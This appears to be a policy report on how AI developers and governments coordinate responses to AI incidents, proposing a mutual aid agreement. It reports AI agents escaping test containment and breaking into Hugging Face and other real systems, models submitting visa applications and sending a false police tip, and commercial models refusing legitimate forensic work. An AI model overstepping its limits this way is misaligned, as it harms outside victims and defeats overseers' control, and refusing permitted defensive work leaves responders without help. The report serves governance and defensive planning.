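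In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that attackers, whom it linked to China, were using flaws in its Exchange email software. Tens of thousands of American organisations were exposed, many too small to have security staff. The White House formed a second group and, for the first time, invited companies to the group's meetings. Microsoft soon released a tool that let small businesses protect their servers with one click, and the White House credited the companies' involvement with speeding up its release. The number of vulnerable servers in the United States fell from over 120,000 to under 10,000 by late March.

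Many patched servers still contained back doors that the attackers had left. In April, the FBI got a warrant to remove hundreds of these without asking the owners first. Its authority to do so came from the court rather than from a coordination group's agreement.

GAO reviewed both responses in 2022. Agencies told it that working with companies had made them more efficient and that a central forum had helped. They also complained that sharing information among themselves was slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept enough records for investigators to use. A coordination group can get logs of an incident only if its members were already keeping them when it happened.

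### The directive and the plan in 2026

PPD-41 appears to be still in force, although its future is uncertain. A 2025 executive order called for a review of many preparedness policies but not of PPD-41, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. That December, DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the White House planned to re-examine the directive, including its lead agencies and coordination structures. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime* (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026) describes the cyber strategy, released on March 6, 2026, as six high-level pillars. No replacement for PPD-41 seems to have followed.

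The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out the directive's arrangements in more detail. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* in November 2026. The draft keeps the coordination group and the FBI's and CISA's roles. It also includes a six-level severity scale, from white for an insignificant event to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives.

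In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and other companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure without waiting for the government. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators of essential services have lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

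### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines, many of them because their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier. Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. By registering just one of those names, the worm's author could control the machines as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

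Researchers analysed the Conficker worm, worked out in advance which domain names it would use, and started registering them before its author could. One researcher, Rick Wesson, initially paid for some of the names with a personal credit card. In February 2009 the effort became public as the Conficker Working Group. Its members included Microsoft, competing security companies, companies that run domain registries, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

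The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1. The names were spread across the domains of 103 countries and territories, such as .fr for France and .in for India, according to SecurityWeek. The registries that run these domains generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, and local laws sometimes made it hard for them to block names. The group had a few weeks to persuade them, and most cooperated.

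No member of the group could give orders to another. Each registry blocked names under its own authority, and each security company updated its own products. Like the utilities' cyber mutual aid programme, the group relied on voluntary cooperation. ICANN's June 2009 slides, *Conficker Summary and Review*, call trust a critical element of the group's success.

The Department of Homeland Security funded a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone interviewed thought the group had succeeded in keeping the worm's author from using the botnet. Many of them had taken part in the effort, so they were partly judging their own work. The worm's author could also still update infected machines, because the version from early 2009 let them pass updates directly to each other, which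 no registry could block. In April, a new variant reached machines that were already infected. The group made the botnet much harder to use, but it may also have been lucky that the worm's author did so little with it.

By its own account, the group's biggest failure was that it did not clean the infected machines. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) notes that millions were still infected when the review came out. This is not surprising, since the machines belonged to strangers all over the world and the group had no authority over them. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that another key failure was not identifying Conficker's author. Some participants complained that the American government had contributed very little, although its agencies could have helped with both problems.

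Microsoft later said the thinking behind the group was the foundation for its work against other botnets, including Waledac, Rustock and Kelihos. In those cases, the companies still did the technical work, but they no longer relied only on persuasion, because Microsoft asked courts for orders to seize the domains or servers that the attackers used.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | Oil spills | PPD-41 | Conficker |
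|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal law, which lets the coordinator direct the company | Each agency's existing powers, which the directive does not change | Each member's control over its own systems |
| Role of the company at fault | Pays, does much of the work and can share command | Suppliers of the flawed software can join the group but need not | None, since the author was an unknown criminal, but Microsoft helped lead the effort |
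| Access to evidence | Largely through the company, which had reason to understate the leak | Through victims and suppliers, with gaps where nobody had kept logs | Open to any researcher with a copy of the worm |
| Result | BP closed the well after almost three months, and public trust suffered | Exposed servers fell quickly in 2021, but agencies shared information slowly | The author made little use of the botnet, but millions of machines stayed infected |

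The cases show fairly clearly where each arrangement had trouble. In the Gulf, the government had the legal power to direct BP from the first day but took weeks to gather people who could question BP's engineers. The Conficker group had excellent engineers from the start but could do nothing about computers whose owners ignored the warnings. The differences in results don't show which arrangement was best, because the problems were so different. Building a cap to stop a leak a mile under water is harder than compiling a list of domain names to block.

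The oil-spill rules seem the most useful model when one company has caused the incident and can stop it, as a developer usually can with its own agents. This holds whatever part that company plays in the command. A jailbreak that works on several models is more like Conficker, because each developer can repair its own model and nobody needs to give orders as long as they all act.

Shared access to evidence is the hardest part of the Conficker response for AI developers to copy. Any security company could take the worm apart in its own laboratory and check what its rivals had found. AI developers can check a jailbreak in a similar way, by trying it on their own models. But the logs of a misbehaving agent and the weights of a closed model usually stay on one company's systems, so rivals who wanted to help would depend on what that company chose to show them or what a government could make it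 hand over.

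## How AI developers and governments respond together now

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Neither company's account mentions an earlier agreement on how to handle such an event together, and they had to work out their response as they went along.

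### Two companies with half the evidence each

OpenAI had its first chance to notice the problem in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, when they should have been able to do neither. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not learn how significant this was. They blocked the routes they knew about, rebuilt the affected software and let the tests resume, but by July 8 the agents were back on the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

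Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring in the week of July 13, after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company announced the attack on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

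OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with the company's own tests, which were still running.

On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were the attacker, which it announced on July 21.

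The companies took four days after their first contact to discover that they were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and OpenAI had the records of its agents. A standing arrangement might have led them to compare these records sooner, for instance by requiring every developer to check its running tests whenever a member reports an attack by unknown agents. This would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might have limited the damage at OpenAI, where the agents kept breaking into a research cluster until July 19.

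Hugging Face also needed help that AI developers were well placed to give. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse the attacker's log, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually take.

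A hospital in the same position would probably not have the staff or hardware to do this. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams after Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. Developers could solve much of this problem cheaply by approving responders in advance and keeping someone on call who can lift the restrictions for them. Some victims may still prefer to run a model on their own machines, since this keeps the attacker's data and any stolen passwords on site.

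### The investigation

OpenAI led the investigation into its own agents. According to its first public account and later updates (OpenAI, 2026), it worked with Hugging Face and asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the agents had done. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also notified other affected services directly after finding that the agents had used four accounts across four of them.

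OpenAI published its preliminary findings early, but most others had to wait for the details. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were publicly demanding more information. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions the day before. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. An agreement on who pays for what, like the one states have in EMAC, would have settled such funding questions before the incident.

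The full reports came out on August 26, which was 36 days after OpenAI announced its involvement. That is quick for a thorough investigation but slow for a warning to other developers, who could have used the main findings in July even if some later turned out to be wrong.

METR and Redwood saw more of the evidence than other outsiders, but under conditions OpenAI set. Simon points out that they worked on OpenAI's premises, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information and influenced the emphasis of the final text. OpenAI let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the most detailed records are still sealed.

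Simon concludes that the responsible organisations, as well as the agents, failed to coordinate. This conclusion also rests on another incident, in which OpenAI agents left about 17,000 edits on a dormant German-language programming wiki from May onwards. The wiki's moderator began deleting the pages, and an outside group of researchers reconstructed what had happened. Simon worked from published accounts and did not see the agents' transcripts, but the conclusion is about how the organisations behaved towards one another, which the public record covers fairly well.

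OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles a delegation of authority under ICS, since someone on duty at night can stop an expensive test without reaching an executive. The published rules do not mention any way for an outside victim to request a pause.

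### What developers found in their own records

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* describes the cause as a configuration error that left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a closed simulation, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

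On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed a similar problem in one of its own tests. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations. A developer may therefore have to learn from a government evaluator what its model has done.

Contractors complicate matters further, because when two companies run a test together, each can easily assume that the other is monitoring it. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar repeated questions that Anthropic's first reply had not answered. It asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside security company, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

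Google's Gemini model also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

OpenAI's worst delay in notifying a victim came after one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. In September, OpenAI revealed six more incidents alongside its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Simon objects that this framework is one company's rules, not a standard that the other affected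 organisations have adopted.

Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. Hoefer describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

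Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months.

The delays in Philadelphia and Australia had different causes. Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, so it needed better monitoring. OpenAI knew about the breach in Australia but took a month to tell the government. A mutual aid agreement could help much more with this kind of delay in reporting, because its members name their contacts beforehand, as EMAC's states and the utilities in the cyber programme do. An early warning only needs to tell the contact that an agent may have entered a particular system, so that the system's owner can check the logs. The developer doesn't need to explain the cause at that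 point.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers do have one standing agreement for exchanging this kind of information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI among them, signed it in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
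- Threats involve unauthorised access to models or attempts to manipulate them. Members can share details of likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company seems to have a capability of concern, so OpenAI could probably have used the agreement to warn the other members. The executives who publicly asked for details may not have worked for member firms, so their complaints don't show whether OpenAI gave that warning.

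The agreement is less useful to a victim outside the Forum, who has to rely on a member getting in touch. It also deals only with information. The Forum's description does not mention lending staff, reimbursing a company that helps or choosing someone to direct the work.

The description also omits what a member may do with the information it receives. The utilities' non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, lets a company use what it learns about a threat to protect its own systems. AI developers would need a similar rule before they could speak frankly. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability in its model also reveals that the ability is possible, and perhaps how to produce it.

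### Federal guidance and the Super Intelligence Force

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. Several address problems that appeared in July. Under these, developers should have a channel for reports from outsiders, a quick way to stop agents, and checks on containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's restart in early July illustrates why developers need those checks.

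The guidance also defines near-misses as events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to Hoefer, it provides channels for sharing information about near-misses with the three agencies. It also calls for tamper-resistant logs and after-action reports, which would help with one complaint about the SolarWinds and Exchange responses, that some agencies had not kept enough records.

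The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of the ten titles mentions borrowing experts from another developer or setting up a joint command.

The meaning of "control incident" may also need clarifying. Under the guidance, an incident may or may not affect anyone outside the company. Four days later, a press statement from NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer might read the statement as excluding an escape that its staff stop before the agents reach the internet, although other developers could learn a lot from such an escape.

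The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on October 4, is also working on incident reporting. It demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to design the reporting process. Hoefer notes that the Force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents, so its process could cover many shared incidents.

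The Force began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Counting from mid-October, the deadline would fall in February 2027. No finished reporting process seems to have appeared by early December. For now, a developer with an urgent problem may have to decide whether to call the Force, the FBI, or one of the three agencies behind the guidance.

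The U.S. government can act forcefully when it is worried about one company's model. In June, the administration, citing security concerns, made Anthropic disable a powerful new model, as PBS News Hour reported in *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026). Such an order can take a model out of use, but it doesn't provide the people needed to work out what went wrong.

### The White House accord

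On September 29, shortly before the Force began work, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord on Truth Social. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign, so a group based on either the Forum's members or the accord's signatories would leave out important companies.

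The voluntary accord on AI standards is mostly about each company policing itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) also describes a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and audits.

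An auditor who already knows a company's systems could be very useful in an emergency. But the auditor's job under the accord is to check the company's controls, and a promise to undergo audits does not commit anyone to help a competitor.

The accord may develop further. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people oversee it. The text also allows for the steps to become law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". If the signatories wanted to add a duty to help one another, they would have a forum to propose it in.

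### Reporting laws

Unlike the accord, reporting laws are binding, but they may not apply to incidents like those of 2026. Fischer and Presta find that no American federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. They compare the state and European rules:

| Law | Deadline | Application to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold |
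| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | Neither takes effect until the beginning of 2027, and both define incidents in essentially the same way as California |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is unclear whether it had to |

The uncertainty in Europe comes from the definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The intrusion arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. The EU's AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

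Under California's SB 53, developers report to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates fire mutual aid across the state. Its staff already know how to match requests with available crews, and they routinely work with ICS. However, SB 53 uses the office only to receive and handle reports, and creates no equivalent of the fire service's annual list of people and equipment. Adding AI specialists to such a list would be a fairly natural next step, although a state office would have difficulty coordinating companies and victims in several countries.

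American law also gives AI developers less reason to prepare for incidents than it gives oil companies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when agents act by themselves, it is unclear who is responsible, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for the break-ins. An oil company knows before it drills that it will have to pay for a spill, so it has good reason to contract for clean-up boats in advance.

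### What better reporting could and could not fix

The research organisation GovAI argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, that current laws do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them or that other developers learn from them. The public heard about the recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own disclosures. The European rules don't require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

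GovAI recommends that the laws cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. With better tracing in July, Hugging Face could have identified the agents as OpenAI's when it detected them and asked OpenAI to stop them straight away.

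A duty to report near-misses might have helped even earlier, but only if OpenAI's managers had understood the significance of what their staff had seen. The team that saw agents using an unauthorised channel in late May did not get this information to the people who needed it. A law cannot make a company report something its staff have not recognised as important. Drills with other developers might help, because people who have practised with another company's warning signs may be quicker to spot their own.

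Companies may also hold back because, as Hoefer notes, a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The Force may be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, says the Force is urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is weak evidence of a policy change, and limits on regulatory liability would not necessarily stop private victims from suing.

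GovAI's remaining recommendation is that developers plan how to fix what went wrong, and that someone check that they follow through and that the rest of the industry learns from the incident. All seven recommendations would improve what people know about incidents, and some would shorten future ones, but none would give a developer extra engineers during an incident.

Reporting by developers also helps little when no developer is running the model. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The models run on local machines, so the company that released one could not see the worm or switch it off. Responders would have to find and clean the infected machines, as in the Conficker case, and would need help from many organisations that have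 never trained an AI model.

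## Writing a mutual aid agreement for AI developers

AI developers have no existing mutual aid agreement to copy, so the clauses proposed below adapt the states' compact and the utilities' pacts to companies that compete with one another. The response times, rates and deposits are invented starting points that members would need to negotiate and test in drills.

### Who signs

An agreement among frontier developers alone would be the quickest to negotiate, but it would leave out other organisations that could be involved in an incident, including as victims. Developers' engineers know the most about how large models misbehave, but a stolen model or an AI-powered worm may run where developers cannot see it. Cloud providers can search their own machines, and model hosts such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous file. Outside evaluators run some of the tests in which agents have reached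 real systems.

Each extra signatory makes leaks more likely and negotiations longer. A reasonable compromise is for developers to sign the whole agreement, while cloud providers, hosts and evaluators accept the rules on confidentiality and evidence and commit only to the help they can give. A two-page joining form could let an outside victim accept the same rules for a single incident. Hugging Face could have used such a form in July 2026.

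The Frontier Model Forum's members could start the group, but it should also admit other developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to the Forum. A rival left out of a useful group might complain to the antitrust authorities, so the entry test should be objective. It could require each company to have a duty officer who answers at any hour and a list of staff it could lend.

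### What members can lend

| Aid | What it could expose | Safer way to lend it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection signatures | Clues to how the sender detects abuse | Send only the pattern to look for |
| Account blocking | Very little, since each company acts on its own systems | Share the evidence and let each company decide |
| Computing capacity | The borrower's data, if it sits on the lender's machines | Pay for capacity at a cloud provider that is not a rival |
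| Access to a stronger model for defence | The model's abilities, and the borrower's evidence | Give temporary access through the lender's servers, with a cap on use |
| Log forensics | Customers' prompts and the model's reasoning | Work on a neutral organisation's machines, after removing unrelated data |
| Analysts | Whatever either side's people see or hear | Send security staff who do not train models |

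The first three kinds of aid expose few trade secrets. A detection signature describes the traces an attack leaves, such as a network address or an odd sequence of requests. According to Just Security, CNAS has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt will compute the same hash, so they can find a match without showing each other their customers' messages. An attacker can avoid a match by changing a word, so patterns of behaviour are also worth sharing.

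Lending access to a stronger model is riskier. The lender keeps the weights on its own servers, but the borrower could collect the model's answers and train a competing model on them, a practice known as distillation. Banning distillation and capping the number of requests would reduce this risk. The borrower also takes a risk, because it has to send its evidence to a rival.

Log forensics and visiting analysts expose more of a developer's confidential information than other kinds of aid. Someone investigating why an agent evaded its monitors may have to read the agent's reasoning, which could reveal how the developer trained it. Members could begin with signatures, blocking and computing capacity, and start lending people after a year of joint drills.

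### Whether rivals may lawfully help one another

American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. Lending analysts to stop an intrusion would probably fall under the rule of reason, since the companies would still compete for customers.

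A joint pause in development is much harder to defend because it limits what the companies produce. Lawfare describes it as the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

Officials are also suspicious of developers' request that Congress and regulators grant a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao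 (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A mutual aid agreement should leave out joint pauses, so that a court case about slowdowns does not also stop members from lending analysts. Each developer could still take its own model offline at any time.

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation the law already allows. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The developers' lawyers seem more cautious. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. Mutual aid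 would require developers to act together, which goes beyond what these lawyers have been comfortable with.

The best existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency CISA. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows private companies to exchange information about a cyber threat for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. The exemption also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating the threat, which seems to include lending analysts to trace an intruder.

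It is less clear which AI incidents count as cyber threats. Just Security argues that the 2015 Act does not cover current AI risks, while Felstead sees some merit in applying it to safety research. Agents that break into a company's network plainly threaten its computers, whoever built them. But a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon may not threaten any computer, so members should not count on the exemption in that case.

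The Act may also lapse within days. It expired in September 2025, and Congress renewed it retroactively for one year in February 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. It now expires on December 11, 2026, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not support a long extension without new limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

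Short lapses in the Act may not stop existing groups from sharing information. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that sharing had not changed much. But he thought the uncertainty might discourage organisations from starting. AI developers would be starting, so their agreement should specify which kinds of aid continue if the Act lapses and which need a lawyer's approval first.

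The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would fit mutual aid better. It would exempt information and assistance that companies exchange in good faith to reduce serious AI security risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel. Companies would have to prove in court that they qualified, and those receiving help would need internal controls against using it for other purposes. The exemption would not cover boycotts, so members should share evidence about an abusive account and let each company decide whether to block it.

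Nine members from both parties have sponsored the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), but Congress does not appear to have passed either version. Until it does, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials state whether they would challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is a serious problem for a company that needs help immediately. The delay matters less for a standing agreement, which officials can examine before any incident. The department also moved faster for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. A favourable letter makes government action less likely but does not rule it out, and it would not stop a private lawsuit.

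### Triggers, requests and refusals

AI developers have no governor to declare an emergency, as EMAC requires, and waiting for a federal agency to do so could delay aid by a day. A simpler rule would let a member's duty officer request aid whenever an incident meets a written definition. Members could base that definition on the list of risks in the U.S. Senate bill, which includes stolen models, help with biological weapons and AI systems that people can no longer monitor or shut down. Using that list would keep requests within the bill's exemption if it became law.

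When a member or an outside victim reports an attack by unknown agents, every developer should automatically check its running tests and reply within four hours. With this rule in place in July 2026, OpenAI might have found its own agents up to three days sooner.

For other requests, the duty officer could acknowledge the message within 30 minutes and accept or refuse within four hours. Remote analysts could start within 12 hours, and those who need to travel could arrive within 36. These limits are guesses, and members could run a few night-time drills to check whether they can meet them.

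A request for help should state the number of people needed, their skills, the length of the job, the systems they will access and the person who will assign their work. A request for "six AI experts" would be as unhelpful as the requests for "search and rescue" after Katrina. Members could agree on standard types of personnel, such as a log analyst, a cloud engineer and a specialist in model behaviour, and on a short description of what each must be able to do.

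Members also need a right to refuse, for the same reasons as states and utilities. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American law, the 2015 Act creates no duty to share information, warn others or act on a warning, so any duty must come from the agreement. Under the agreement proposed here, members must always pass on urgent warnings and check their own tests, but may refuse everything else. They should give their reasons for refusing only to the organisation that runs the scheme, because a rival who heard "we need our analysts ourselves" could infer that they are under attack.

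### Control of lent staff

The states' division of authority works reasonably well for companies. The requesting developer has operational control, so it can ask the visiting team to search a particular set of logs by evening, but that team's leader decides who does which part. The agreement should let the leader refuse a task that looks illegal or unsafe, or that would expose more of the host's secrets than the work requires. Who directs the whole response is a separate decision.

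Analysts lent to another developer also need permission to work on its systems. Under the U.S. Code, a company may monitor another company's systems for cybersecurity purposes, or run defensive measures on them, only with that company's written consent. Members could sign a standard consent form in advance and fill in the names of the systems during the incident. But a developer can consent only for its own systems, so if its agents have entered a hospital's network, the hospital must agree before anyone's analysts examine it.

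### Rivals who spy or free-ride

Competitors might use an emergency to learn one another's secrets, or accept help for years without giving any. The risk of spying is greatest when one developer's staff visit another. Free-riding matters more when developers lend analysts, who cannot do their normal work while they are away, than when they share warnings and signatures, which take almost no effort to copy.

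Members can first limit how a recipient uses what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's public page on its information-sharing agreement doesn't mention such limits, but the Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A mutual aid agreement could use the same list and expressly forbid using shared information to make models more capable, set prices or win customers. The 2015 Act would reinforce these limits, because companies that receive threat information under it must follow the sender's lawful restrictions.

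Purpose limits are difficult to enforce because an engineer who has seen a clever training method will still remember it a year later, even if the company has deleted the files. Members should therefore choose cleared staff in advance, from security teams that do not design or train models. Each person would sign a confidentiality promise and stay off model development for six months after a visit. This rule would often exclude the people who best understand a model's odd behaviour, but an outside evaluator could provide some of that expertise.

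Members may also want to promise not to hire one another's visiting staff. They should take legal advice first, because agreements between employers not to recruit can break antitrust law.

A neutral host would further reduce the need for visits. It could be a non-profit or a university laboratory that keeps the list of contacts, receives requests and provides secure machines for examining logs. The agreement would set in advance who could read the logs and what they could publish, whereas METR and Redwood had to work under OpenAI's conditions. But a host that stores several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for thieves, so it should hold only the records an incident requires and return them or lock them away afterwards.

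The agreement also has to provide for reciprocity, because under the U.S. Code a company that shares threat information gains no right to receive similar information in return. The host could keep a record of requests, offers and refusals that all members can see. Every developer would list a minimum number of analysts, scaled to its size. A developer that refused most requests for a year would lose any right to free help, but it should still receive warnings, because an attacker could simply use its model if other members left it unaware of a jailbreak.

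### Evidence and later lawsuits

As soon as a member reports a shared incident, every member involved should stop deleting relevant logs. Each owner should keep the original files and give the host copies, along with a hash of each file so that anyone can later check for changes. Analysts on loan should record which files they opened and what they changed. If confidentiality rules require them to delete their notes afterwards, they should wait until lawyers confirm that no court or investigator needs the notes.

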